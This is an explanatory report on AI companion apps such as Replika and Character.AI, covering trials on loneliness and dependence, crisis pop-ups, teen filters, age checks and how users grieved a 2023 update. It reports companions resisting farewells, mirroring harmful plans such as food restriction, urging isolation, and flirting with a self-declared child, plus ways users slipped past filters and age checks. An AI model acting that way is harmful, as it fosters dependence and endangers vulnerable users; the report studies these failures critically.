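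In a later experiment, people spent 15 minutes a day for a week talking to a version of Jessie with a memory, while a control group only reported how lonely they felt. Chatbot users' loneliness fell by about six points on average during each session, but most of the relief had worn off by the next one. From one day to the next, their loneliness fell by only about one point, compared with about 1.4 points in the control group. After a chat, users were on average less lonely than the control group, but this difference did not grow over the week.

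A third experiment compared Jessie with an unemotional assistant and a chatbot limited to simple tasks such as arithmetic, all running on GPT-4. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 points with the assistant, but did not fall with the limited chatbot. Whether users felt heard explained more of the difference than how competent the chatbot seemed to them.

The experiments on short-term relief are good, and the effect is probably real. It may also help explain dependence. Relief that comes within 15 minutes and has mostly gone by the next day gives a lonely person a reason to return every evening. Using something to change one's mood is also one of Griffiths's components of addiction. De Freitas and colleagues did not test whether participants found it harder to stop.

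Human company may reduce loneliness more than an AI companion does when the contact lasts longer than 15 minutes. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which daily texting with a randomly assigned peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with an AI companion. Participants had first met their peers briefly in person, which may have given the peers an advantage.

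### Trials lasting weeks

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) is the most direct trial of a commercial companion app. Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 adults to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants sent screenshots as proof, and 155 finished the study.

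Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness or social health, which the researchers measured with questions about friendships, family and belonging. Its users reported a stronger desire for company and support than the group that played word games after one and two weeks, but not after three. Users who saw Replika as more humanlike also thought it had affected their relationships more, mostly for the better, but their social health scores did not reflect this.

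Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika group said they had kept using the app, compared with 62% of the word-game group who said they had kept playing. So the typical person who tries Replika for three weeks does not get hooked, at least not more than on Wordle, which is itself designed as a daily habit.

The trial can't rule out dependence in a minority of users. The Replika group had 78 people, so a serious problem affecting one user in 50 would probably appear once or twice and could easily not appear at all. The participants were also paid to chat and had not sought out a companion. Guingrich and Graziano found no difference between more and less vulnerable participants in how much Replika seemed to affect their relationships, but the more vulnerable group had only 31 people.

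They also summarise two trials of general chatbots. Chandra and colleagues (2025) encouraged 89 people to use one for social and emotional conversation for five weeks, and compared them with 60 who used AI as usual. Attachment rose in the first group, but dependency did not. Fang and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. Those who used it for longer were lonelier, socialised less and showed more signs of emotional dependence, although the differences were small.

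That last finding is correlational, although it is sometimes cited as experimental evidence that heavy use causes dependence. The experiment randomly assigned the topic of conversation and whether people used text or voice, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so lonelier people may have talked for longer.

In a newer trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked 625 regular ChatGPT users from more than 30 AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the block ended, among the 442 people who answered a final survey. Some participants said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise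 have sought from ChatGPT.

This is stronger evidence of displacement than any of the surveys provide, but it isn't about companionship. Most participants (84%) used AI most often for productivity, and a fifth had never used it socially. Stopping AI use had no significant effect on mood or general well-being. Zhao and colleagues note that earlier studies of similar length also found little change in well-being, including Kirk and colleagues' trial of different levels of relationship-seeking behavior in a model.

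The same design would suit companion apps well because it starts with existing users, but it would need careful recruitment. Participants in the ChatGPT trial had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and someone badly dependent on a companion might refuse.

### What the evidence covers for minors

The two Character.AI surveys, the chat-log study and the Replika trial included only adults. The strongest claims about minors, that companions have contributed to withdrawal, self-harm or death, rest on individual cases. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, for example, the mother of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III alleges that he became deeply attached to a Character.AI character and withdrew from offline activities before he died by suicide. Such a case can provide detailed evidence of how one relationship developed, but not of how often this happens. Even with complete chat logs, it is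 hard to establish what would have happened without the app.

Estimates of how many teenagers use companions, and for what, come from surveys. In Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, 12% of teenagers had used AI companions for emotional or mental health support. The evidence that some teenagers feel dependent comes from their own accounts, such as the Reddit posts. Neither source shows whether companions make teenagers lonelier or more dependent, or whether teenagers are more susceptible than adults. Teenagers may be more susceptible because they are still learning to handle conflict and intimacy with other people, but trials of adults can't test this.

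## Crisis messages, filters, teen models and time notices

A company can add many safeguards without ending open-ended chat. It can show crisis messages, filter what characters write, give teenagers a more cautious model, remind users how long they have been chatting and send reports to parents.

Character.AI introduced all of these safeguards between October 2024 and March 2025, while facing lawsuits. Sewell Setzer III's mother filed one of them, the Garcia case, in October 2024, after his death earlier that year. According to Common Sense Media (2024), her main allegation is that Character.AI and its founders knowingly designed and marketed a predatory chatbot to children and caused his death. The company offered its condolences and announced its first new safeguards the same week. In December, parents filed another suit over a 17-year-old and an 11-year-old, and Character.AI announced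 more measures within days, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024).

### Crisis messages

The October announcement included a crisis pop-up. When the app detects a keyword related to suicide or self-harm, it shows a message urging the user to contact the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*.

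Character.AI later gave Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, more detail about what triggers the crisis message. According to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, which covers July to September 2025, the app compared every user's messages with a list of terms. For users under 18, a classifier also checked the character's replies, so a reply about self-harm could trigger the message even if the teenager had used none of the listed terms.

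A list of terms is cheap and fast, but it misses people who describe despair in ordinary words. It also reacts to a detective story in which the hero investigates a suicide. A classifier can take more account of context, but the company has to decide how sensitive to make it. Typically, the classifier gives each message m a score s(m), and the app shows the pop-up when

s(m) ≥ t,

where t is a threshold that the company sets. A lower threshold catches more people in danger but also interrupts more people who are fine.

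Suppose one message in 1,000 comes from someone in danger, and a classifier catches 90% of those messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 messages, it flags 90 real crises and 999 false alarms, so only about 8% of the crisis pop-ups reach someone in danger. That may be acceptable, since showing a crisis line to someone who doesn't need it does little harm. But an app built for fiction probably produces more false alarms than most, and each one interrupts a story. Dominic Perella, then Character.AI's interim chief executive, told Axios that models made for entertainment should be "fun to talk to". That goal gives a company a commercial reason to set the threshold for showing a pop-up high.

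The first version of the pop-up seems to have missed a lot. When reporters at the technology news site Futurism tested it, it rarely appeared, even when they stated suicidal intent outright. Character.AI has changed its systems since, but it is hard to tell from outside how much better they are. The company told eSafety that its monitoring did not produce an error rate but did measure precision (the share of flagged messages that really are a problem) and recall (the share of real problems that the system flags). The regulator's report doesn't include either figure, though they are the two that would be most useful to an outsider.

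Even when a crisis pop-up appears at the right moment, the user still has to make the call. Pop-ups are worth having because they cost almost nothing and may reach someone when they most need help.

### Filters and the teenage model

In December 2024 Character.AI announced a separate language model for users under 18. The Verge's *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens* reports that the company wanted "more conservative" limits on replies, particularly romantic ones.

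Character.AI told eSafety that it had given the model in its teenage version extra training and guardrails, which should make it write fewer unsuitable replies. Classifiers then checked teenagers' messages and the model's replies, and the company had adjusted these classifiers to block a larger share of content on harmful topics. The app also offered teenagers fewer characters. A copy of the company's community guidelines on ConductAtlas, a site that archives such documents, says the platform has hundreds of millions of user-made characters. No moderation team could read that many descriptions, so a smaller selection for teenagers makes sense.

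Users noticed the filters mainly when a reply failed to appear. According to eSafety, the app then showed a pop-up telling the user to follow the rules, even though the model had generated the blocked reply.

TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* reports that Character.AI also limited teenagers' ability to edit a character's replies. This closes a loophole, because a user who can rewrite the character's last message can insert content that the filter blocks and get the model to continue from there.

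All of this depends on identifying which users are teenagers. When the teen model launched, a spokesperson told CBS News that users reported their own age and that the site stopped anyone who failed the age check from trying again. A 15-year-old who entered an adult's date of birth the first time would have got the adult model. eSafety found that Character.AI still had no robust age assurance in September 2025. After the company ended open-ended chat for minors and began checking existing children's accounts, the US group ParentsTogether reported that new accounts registered to adults still faced no age check.

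### Time notices, disclaimers and parental reports

The time notice addresses dependence more directly because it responds to how much someone uses the app, not what they write. Character.AI notified users under 18 after an hour. At first they could dismiss the notice by clicking a box, but in December 2024 the company told Axios that it planned to remove that option "eventually".

An hour is a crude threshold. Axios describes a reminder after an hour-long session. If the timer restarts with each session, a teenager who chats for 50 minutes six times a day never sees it, while one who spends a single Sunday writing a fantasy story sees it several times. It is also unclear how many teenagers stop when the notice appears. If they say goodbye, the character may ask them to stay. Character.AI was among the apps whose characters sometimes resisted farewells in tests by De Freitas and colleagues.

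Character.AI also revised its disclaimers, which remind users that characters aren't real. They may help with bad advice, since someone who remembers that a "doctor" is fictional is less likely to follow its instructions. They probably do much less about attachment, since the Reddit posts showed that people can stay attached to a companion they know is artificial. In a risk assessment of Character.AI, Common Sense Media also found that some characters contradicted the disclaimer by claiming to be real.

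Character.AI introduced reports to parents in March 2025. Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025) describes a weekly email with the teenager's average daily time on the platform, the characters they talked to most and the time spent with each. These reports are potentially the most useful of the early measures for spotting dependence. If a daughter's use rises from half an hour a day to four hours, nearly all of it with one character, her parents have good reason to ask about it, and they also know whether she has stopped seeing her friends.

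But the teenager had to set up the report by entering a parent's email address and inviting them, according to a copy of Character.AI's safety page on ConductAtlas. The teenager could later ask to remove the address, but the parent had to confirm the request. The parents in both 2024 lawsuits said they hadn't known that their children used Character.AI, so an optional report probably wouldn't have reached them. Teenagers who are hiding heavy use are also the least likely to send the invitation.

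By 2026 the reports seem to have become less informative. The company k-ID, which provides age checks and parental controls, describes a version that gives parents daily screen time totals and a weekly digest. It mentions no breakdown by character, and parents can't see messages or set a time limit. The loss matters less than it would have in 2025, because by 2026 minors could no longer have open-ended chats on accounts registered with their real age.

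### Safeguards at other companion apps

The best comparison between companies comes from eSafety, which required answers from Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and the smaller Chub AI. The table covers July to September 2025.

| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directs users to support when they mention self-harm | Yes | No | No |
| Checks users' messages for self-harm | On all models | Not on 22% of models | Not on 50% of models |
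| In-app reminders | Time notice after an hour, for under-18s | No robust ones reported | No robust ones reported |
| Staff responsible for trust and safety | 37 | 6.5 | None dedicated |

These are the companies' own answers, and eSafety did not test the apps. Chai's entry for referrals is also open to dispute. eSafety lists Chai among the companies that did not direct users to help, but Chai said that when it detected an intention to self-harm, it switched to a different model that provided "resources and de-escalation".

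Character.AI was clearly ahead on crisis support, but it also had far more users to protect. In those three months, it confirmed 642 user reports about self-harm as breaches of its rules, compared with 28 at Chai and 2 at Nomi. Character.AI had 37 safety staff, including 16 moderators, 11 of whom were contractors.

eSafety also asked about sentiment analysis, which estimates whether a text expresses positive or negative feelings. The idea is to notice when a conversation takes a bad turn. None of the companies used it. Chai called it "a technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling" and said that it tried to identify what the user intended instead. There is something to this, since a good tragedy would register as a crisis from beginning to end. Nomi argued that a well-trained language model learns to recognise distress by itself and responds with more empathy than a separate detector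 would allow. That may well be true of some models, but Nomi no longer recorded error rates for some of its safety tools and had never known them for others, so its answers offer little evidence either way. Character.AI said it was working on a sentiment system.

Chai told the regulator that it used a reward model to keep sexual and self-harm content out of replies. Its engineers had used the same kind of model to lengthen conversations. A company that scores replies both for safety and for how long they keep people talking has to decide how much weight to give each score.

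Some of these answers are out of date. Nomi said it had since added a hidden instruction for every companion to reject encouragement of self-harm. Chai Research now lists urgent-help services on a safety page and says users can confirm their age with a selfie or an identity document.

eSafety did not send notices to the owners of Replika or Talkie, so its report has no equivalent answers from them. For Replika, there is now a detailed outside test.

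### Testing apps with simulated users in distress

In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) had a language model play vulnerable users over long conversations. Eight of the nine personas were men and women with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) or an eating disorder, and the ninth was a man from the misogynistic "incel" subculture. A clinical psychologist chose the most plausible persona descriptions. To check the personas, they had the model fill in standard questionnaires in character, and every persona scored in the severe or clinical range for its condition.

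Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the personas' messages. The same model, given separate instructions, scored each message for how well it fitted the persona and the situation, and messages scoring below 0.8 out of 1 were rewritten. The personas used paid Replika accounts set to girlfriend or boyfriend mode. Each persona first had 40 exchanges of getting-to-know-you conversation, since an app may treat a new account differently from an established one. It then went through nine scenarios of about 15 turns each. Five of these, including infidelity and sharing financial details, were the same for every persona, and four were specific to the persona's condition, which makes 25 different scenarios in all.

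This produced 1,674 message pairs. GPT-5 labelled each Replika reply as harmful or not and classified it as supportive mirroring, neutral, redirecting the user, or refusing and keeping a boundary.

Replika's replies were harmful in 15.2% of cases, though the paper's breakdown by persona adds up to about 14.2%. The rate varied greatly between scenarios.

| Persona | Scenario | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
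| Eating disorder | Compensating for eating | 62.5% |
| PTSD | Substance use | 56.2% |
| All | Risky sexual roleplay | 48.6% |
| Depression | Withdrawal from other people | 46.9% |
| Incel | Violent fantasy | 31.2% |
| Depression | Passive suicidal thoughts | 6.2% |
| Depression | Active suicidal thoughts | 0% |
| Anxiety | All four anxiety scenarios | 0% |

Replika gave no harmful replies to the depressed personas in the scenario about active suicidal thoughts, the danger that crisis safeguards target most directly. But when the same personas talked about withdrawing from people, nearly half its replies were harmful, including "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you."

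The usual failure was too much agreement. Supportive mirroring, where the companion affirms and reflects back what the user has just said, made up 90.9% of Replika's replies. These replies were usually fine, but when a persona announced a dangerous plan, 71.8% of them were harmful. Replika told one persona with an eating disorder that it would support her plan to restrict food, and praised her self-awareness.

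Replika refused or kept a boundary in only 23 replies (1.4%), none of them harmful. Of these, 18 went to the hostile incel persona. The two depressed personas got none in 372 replies.

The researchers then ran the same personas and scenarios on Character.AI, collecting 1,586 pairs, and found that 35.7% of replies were harmful. Mirroring was again the main problem. After a persona stated a harmful belief, 34.6% of Character.AI's mirroring replies were harmful, compared with 13.8% of Replika's.

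These percentages don't measure how often ordinary users receive harmful replies, because the researchers chose the personas and scenarios to provoke failures. The figures for single scenarios are also uncertain, since each depression scenario produced only about 32 replies, and 46.9% is about 15 replies from two conversations. GPT-5's labels agreed with human judgements of harm on 86.8% of the 250 pairs that the researchers checked. The disagreement of about 13% is nearly as large as Replika's overall rate of harm, so the true rate could be a good deal higher or lower. Still, the gap between the scenarios about suicide and withdrawal is large, and mirroring dominates by a wide margin. Dependent users are also likely to end up in conversations about not needing anyone.

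Tests aimed at minors have been less systematic. Common Sense Media concluded that Character.AI posed unacceptable risks to anyone under 18. It found the guardrails especially weak in voice mode, where teenagers could easily reach explicit sexual roleplay and dangerous advice. This suggests that the protections for typed chat did not fully carry over to calls. It also noted that Character.AI had removed some harmful characters after press coverage, but that similar ones were easy to find. These findings are good evidence that the safeguards could fail, but they do not include a failure rate to compare with Replika's.

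In October 2026 a reporter for the technology site Android Authority tried and failed to reproduce harmful conversations from 2025 that Kentucky's attorney general describes in a lawsuit (Oberoi, 2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*). This suggests some improvement, but one person's informal test can't establish that the problem has gone, particularly when the original conversations may have built up over a long time.

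### Why content filters miss dependence

Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, lists inappropriate content and overreliance as separate risks of Character.AI. It attributes overreliance to characters that answer instantly at any hour, which a content filter does not change.

Suppose an app checks every message in a conversation and steps in when one of them scores above the threshold. For a conversation with messages m₁ to mₙ, it steps in only if

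max s(mᵢ) ≥ t, for i = 1, …, n.

If a filter scores each message separately and its threshold is 0.8, it never triggers when every message scores 0.05, even if the user sends ten thousand. Dependence is a pattern of use over time, which includes how often the user returns, at what time of night, and what they have given up to spend time on the app.

For example, a 16-year-old tells a character about a bad day at school. The character replies kindly and asks her to come back tomorrow and say how things went. She does, and after a month she is talking to it until 2 a.m. every night, has stopped answering her friends, and has twice deleted and reinstalled the app. None of the messages is sexual, violent or about self-harm, and any one of them could have come from a good friend.

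Sentiment analysis may miss a user who is emotionally dependent on a character, because she may be cheerful throughout her chats. She keeps returning because talking to the character makes her feel better. A system that looks for sadness or anger would be more likely to flag a contented user who enjoys writing tragedies.

A classifier could look for dependence more directly. "You don't need anyone else" is recognisable from a single message, and GPT-5 labelled replies like it as harmful when it could also read what the persona had just said. But this approach only catches blatant cases, and the detectors that Nguyen and colleagues tested missed compulsive return entirely. "Stay a little longer" is even harder to classify, because the same words are pleasant for someone with a free Saturday and harmful for someone who has been trying for a week to get to bed on time.

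An app has some of the missing information, since it logs every visit and stores what users say about their lives. If a user has been chatting late at night for a month and has mentioned wanting to stop, the app could change how the character responds to a goodbye. To do this, the company would have to monitor intimate conversations more closely and encourage some of its most active users to leave.

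## What happened when Replika changed its companions

In February 2023 Luka introduced a filter that made existing Replika companions refuse sexual conversation. Unlike pop-ups and time notices, this safeguard changed the companions' character. Many users reacted as if they had lost a partner, and seven weeks later the company offered existing users their old companions back.

### The removal and the partial restoration

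On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) gives reasons that mostly concern children. Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, did not block people who said they were underage, and sent them unsuitable replies. The Garante was also concerned about emotionally vulnerable people in general, because Luka promoted the app as a way to improve users' mood.

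The order covered only Italy and did not require Luka to remove sexual content. Luka blocked the app there, but it also removed erotic roleplay (flirtation and sexual messages exchanged with the companion) for users everywhere. Erotic roleplay was a subscription feature, and a lifetime subscription cost about $300. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes the removal as a response to the order. Kuyda gave a broader reason, telling Vice that it was hard to make unfiltered models "safe for everyone", according to PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial became an erotic roleplay phenomenon*.

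Luka did not announce the change. Users discovered it when companions that had engaged in erotic roleplay began replying "let's change the subject". On Reddit, users described feeling rejected and heartbroken, and mourned companions they said Luka had "lobotomized". Moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Some users also found their companions duller in ordinary conversation. This complaint is harder to check, and the filter may not have been the only cause, since Luka was also moving to a new language model.

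The company at first insisted the filters would stay. On 24 March it let people who had signed up before 1 February restore their old companions, including erotic roleplay. Kuyda said the only way to make up for users' loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". New users did not get erotic roleplay.

The cut-off date protected existing relationships but did not separate adults from children. The Garante found that Replika had no age checks before the Garante's order, although Luka said its mobile app had them. A 16-year-old who had subscribed in January could therefore have been among the users who got erotic roleplay back.

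### Replika's safeguards since 2023

In June 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend the order if Luka met certain conditions, including better age checks. Luka said it now asked for a date of birth, made anyone who failed wait 24 hours before trying again, and asked users to reconfirm their age if they said they were under 18.

The Garante tested these checks and found ways around them, according to its *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). A child could register with a false date of birth, enter the real one later and keep chatting. Users could avoid the 24-hour wait by opening a private browser window and registering with a different email address. The app reacted to statements about age only when users said unambiguously that they were under 18, and then it only asked them to confirm that they were over 18. In its press release *AI* (2025), the Garante said it had ordered Luka to fix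 these problems and fined the company €5 million.

Luka may since have closed the first gap. According to a Replika help page online in 2026, users can correct their date of birth within 24 to 48 hours, and must confirm their age to continue chatting if they change it later. Luka does not explain there what counts as confirmation. Hwb still describes the app as having no age verification.

Kuyda stepped down as chief executive in early 2025 but still advises the company. In an interview with Rödder in *AI Can’t Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One*, Kuyda defended the lack of identity checks, arguing that most users are over 30 and that checking documents would mean storing government IDs alongside extremely sensitive data. The privacy concern is reasonable, but the claim about age is less reassuring if it relies on what users enter themselves.

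The most detailed account of crisis help is an undated safety post by Replika, apparently from 2023. It describes a "Get Help" button with nine options, such as having a panic attack or being unable to sleep. Most of them start a script designed with therapists, while "I'm in crisis" brings up a hotline number. A classifier labels every message as safe, unsafe, romantic, insult or self-harm. When it detects self-harm, the app chooses a prewritten reply instead of generating one.

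The five categories include self-harm but not isolation or dependence, which may explain why Replika handled active suicidal thoughts so much better than withdrawal from other people in Juneja and Lomidze's tests. By 2026, Replika was using its crisis help page to tell users in immediate danger to leave the app and call emergency services. It is unclear whether Replika still uses the older scripts.

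Replika's content rules are confusing because they differ for text and images. *I tell him everything that I do*, by Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues, cites a Reddit post in which Luka told users that it allowed no nudity in any form and pointed to the risk that Apple or Google would remove the app. But the paper also describes erotic roleplay by text as part of the paid version. Luka had told the Garante in 2023 that new users could not have sexual conversations, and it is hard to establish when, or how far, it relaxed that rule.

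Changes to the models are the least documented. In 2023 Luka told the Garante that it refined its model using reactions such as "love" and "meaningless", ratings of how conversations made users feel, and short extracts from chats. In a safety post, Replika acknowledged that up-votes can teach the model to agree too much, because users tend to reward agreement. Replika planned to move to a larger model, but little public information exists about which models it has used since or whether it has corrected this tendency. In October 2025 Kuyda described a version in testing that could connect to a user's email, calendar, chats and purchases. That access could make the companion more helpful, but probably also harder to give up.

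### Signs of grief after the 2023 update

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote on Replika forums in January and February 2023. They used language models to label each post's sentiment and emotion, and compared posts from before and after 3 February.

| Posts | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| All posts, per day | 93 | 374 |
| Positive, per day | 24 | 60 |
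| Negative, per day | 23 | 141 |
| With mental health terms, such as "I feel alone" | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| With the word "refund" | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points. To rule out a seasonal pattern, the researchers subtracted the change over the same period in 2022, when the share fell by about one point:

0.11 − (−0.01) = 0.12.

Negative posts remained unusually common for nearly a month after Replika's February 2023 update. Their share fell after a different update in June 2023, so users don't react this way to every change.

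Sadness was the most common emotion, at about 43 posts a day, but its small lead over anger, fear and surprise could have been due to chance. Two of the researchers then read 100 of the posts labelled as sad. They judged that 65 explicitly expressed sadness, 60 linked it to changes in the writer's Replika and 40 linked it to losing the companion altogether. These 40 posts are the clearest sign of mourning. A merely dissatisfied customer might demand a refund, as many users did, but would be unlikely to write about the change as a death or a break-up.

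The evidence on mental health is weaker. The share of posts with mental health terms rose fivefold, but that was still only 63 posts. The researchers also read 100 posts related to serious mental health effects. Only 34 explicitly mentioned mental health struggles, though 32 of those blamed changes to the companion. The timing and comparisons leave little doubt that the update caused the outcry on Reddit, but they can't show how many users became unwell or how those who never posted felt.

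Surveys by the same team help explain the reaction. In one, 101 Replika users rated eight relationships for closeness, support and satisfaction, choosing among pictures of increasingly overlapping circles to show closeness. Replika scored higher than a close friend on all three measures, and only a close family member scored higher than Replika. (The abstract says "best human friend", but the survey asked about a close friend.)

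In the other survey, 120 users imagined that various things in their lives had ceased to exist. On a 100-point scale, they expected to mourn a pet most, at 75, followed by their Replika at 64. A favourite brand scored 47. They expected to be about as disappointed to lose their favourite app as to lose Replika, but to mourn Replika more. The mourning ratings therefore seem to measure something other than disappointment at losing a product.

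Both surveys recruited from fan communities, and 72% of participants in the first had monthly subscriptions. That group felt about as close to apps and brands as to colleagues and acquaintances, which suggests some were fairly isolated. The results describe devoted users, who are a minority of those who try Replika but the most likely to be hurt by a sudden change.

### Why a safeguard can feel like a loss

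A Replika normally keeps its name, face and stored memories through an update, but De Freitas and colleagues argue that users judge whether it is still the same companion largely by its personality and how it treats them. They use the term "identity discontinuity" for a change that makes it seem like a different companion. Such changes are easy to cause because many companions share the same language model and filters, so one update can alter all of them overnight.

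The researchers tested this idea by asking 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. In one group's version the companion stayed the same, and in the other's it became cold and lost interest in deep interactions. Half of each group also read that they could return to the original companion. The table shows how much users expected to mourn, out of 100.

| Companion after the update | No option to return | Option to return |
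|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

Coldness in a companion raised expected mourning by 42.1 points when people could not go back to the earlier version, and by 22.8 points when they could. The gap is smaller partly because people whose companion had not changed expected to mourn more when they could go back. The offer may have made them suspect a change they hadn't noticed.

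Improvements can also cause a sense of loss. In a further experiment with 302 users, expected mourning was 14 if nothing changed, 21 if the companion became better at understanding language, and 40 if it could talk to thousands more people and was in love with over 600 of them. Participants in the last group still agreed that the app had become more capable. All these scenarios were imaginary, and people are often poor at predicting how a loss would affect them.

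Henriksen and colleagues found similar complaints about real updates. They analysed 111 posts and 4,401 comments from Replika's largest Reddit forum, drawn from the top posts of 2023 and new posts from 2024. Users reported companions that forgot their names, turned hostile or broke up with them after an update. Some called this "Post Update Blues" and described themselves as Luka's "test bunnies". Users coped by rewording messages, down-voting replies or typing "STOP", and some recreated their companions on other apps. The sample favours posts that attracted attention, so it can't show how common these harms are.

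Such complaints also predate the removal of erotic roleplay. Vidler and Middleweek found the language of intimacy in half of the Replika posts and comments they studied from before 2021. That figure is inflated because they used such language as one criterion for including posts, but it shows that some people already talked about faulty companions in terms of a relationship.

For someone already attached, a safeguard can feel like losing a person. It may also feel like rejection, because the refusal comes from the companion. Someone who has talked to the same partner for two years and suddenly reads "let's change the subject" can't tell whether the company has changed its policy or the partner has lost interest. Announcing the change beforehand would at least make clear that the company was responsible and give users time to prepare. It would also give the company time to arrange support,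 which in 2023 fell partly to volunteer moderators.

Neither team tested notice or gradual change, so the case for them rests mostly on this reasoning. Gradual change could also backfire, because a companion that becomes slightly colder every week might seem like a partner falling out of love. A clear explanation may therefore matter more than a slow transition.

Letting users return to an earlier version is better supported, but it can defeat the purpose of a safeguard. If a company trains companions to stop pleading with users to stay, the most dependent users may be the first to switch back. Luka's compromise has a similar weakness. Withholding erotic roleplay only from new users prevented new attachments to that feature but gave no added protection to people already attached to it.

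### Whether adults should choose their own companions

Many users object to these restrictions altogether. Replika is meant for adults, and the Garante was mainly concerned about children. A reliable age check could protect children without changing adults' companions. Users in Henriksen and colleagues' sample argued that filters intruded on their relationships and that people differ in what makes them feel safe. They suspected that Luka cared more about protecting its business than about protecting them. They were more supportive of restricting sexual images of characters who looked underage.

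The events of 2023 partly support this objection, because the distress that followed the removal of erotic roleplay is better documented than any harm the roleplay had done to adults who wanted it. Kuyda told Rödder, "If it helps you feel better – why not?" when asked about users who pay for intimacy with their Replikas.

Critics can reply that Luka helped to create the attachment it was later asked to respect. Before the removal, it ran advertisements promising "hot roleplay" and "NSFW pics", and users complained of uninvited sexual advances. A company representative told PC Gamer that a single romance-themed advertisement had run for less than two weeks, but the magazine's reporter thought this understated the campaign. Campaign groups have since filed a complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission accusing Replika of fostering dependence.

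This reply makes it harder to treat users' attachment as purely their own choice, but it doesn't entitle Luka to end that attachment however it likes. Advertising shapes many adult tastes that nobody thinks a company should override. If Luka encouraged people to fall in love with its product, it owes them more care when it changes that product, so removing part of it without warning is especially hard to defend.

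The objection also applies to some safeguards much more than others. A filter overrides the choice of a man who enjoys erotic roleplay with his Replika and wants to continue. But if he has decided to stop at midnight and the companion pleads with him to stay, training it to say goodnight helps him do what he chose, so safeguards of that kind are easier to justify to adults. A contented user who has let his friendships lapse and sincerely prefers the companion is a harder case.

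## How Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Its earlier safeguards for teenagers, such as a more cautious model and an hourly time notice, had not limited how long they could talk to a character.

### The decision and the reasons for it

Character.AI said it was responding to news reports, and to regulators' questions about the content teenagers might see and how open-ended chat in general might affect them, "even when content controls work perfectly" (announcement quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). Better filters could have addressed only the concern about content. By ending open-ended chat, the company was accepting that a conversation might harm a teenager even if every message in it was unobjectionable.

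The company was also under a lot of pressure. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission was examining how chatbots from seven companies, including Character.AI, affected children. Several lawsuits over young users were under way. Earlier in October, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had found a character based on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that had logged more than 3,000 conversations. The character kept flirting with a reporter after she told it she was a child.

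Karandeep Anand, then chief executive, called the removal "the right thing to do" because so little was known about the long-term effects on teenagers. According to ccstartup, which appears to republish a Mashable article, Anand also cited OpenAI's acknowledgement that long conversations can become unpredictable, and said a user backlash would not change the decision. The announcement included an apology to teenage users. We can't tell how much of this came from conviction and how much from legal caution.

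Character.AI immediately limited under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day and planned to lower the limit to zero over the next four weeks. The first cap still allowed 14 hours a week, so it would have done little for a dependent teenager, but it gave users time to get used to the change. Unlike Replika's users in 2023, they also knew that the company had made the decision and when it would take effect.

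### What teenagers got instead

The main replacement was Stories, a format similar to a choose-your-own-adventure book. According to Particle News, the user picks two or three characters, a genre and a premise, then makes choices as the plot branches, with AI-generated pictures. A 15-year-old could put a vampire and a detective in a murder mystery and decide which of them opens the locked door, but she couldn't chat with the vampire about her day at school.

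Stories therefore keeps the fiction but removes much of what builds attachment, including private disclosures and a character that responds to the user personally. Teenagers could still make videos and images. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reports that they could also reread their old chats. Rereading them may have softened the loss for some teenagers and prolonged the attachment for others.

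Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI and its founders in January 2026. The *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Stories lets under-18s set up scenarios between characters that show explicit and romantic relationships and violence. Character.AI says it limits sexual and violent content in the feature. The complaint repeats the allegation without describing a particular story, so it is hard to judge how explicit the material is or how often it appears.

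If the allegation is right, the filters on Stories are failing and Character.AI should fix them. But this would be mostly a content problem, because a teenager reading a love scene between two characters is different from a teenager whose companion says it loves her and asks her to stay up a little longer.

### When the removal took effect, and where

Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s on 25 November 2025, according to Australia's eSafety Commissioner and most news reports. Kentucky's complaint gives 24 November in places, citing a company update from three days earlier. Particle News reports that some heavy users got brief grace periods. Colin Adams, the chief executive in 2026, said in a declaration in the company's bankruptcy case that the removal happened over several months.

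These reports are compatible because teenagers lost access at different times. Those who had given their real age were easy to identify and lost access around the announced date. Those who had entered an adult's date of birth kept access until an age check flagged them as minors, and at first those checks ran only in the United States.

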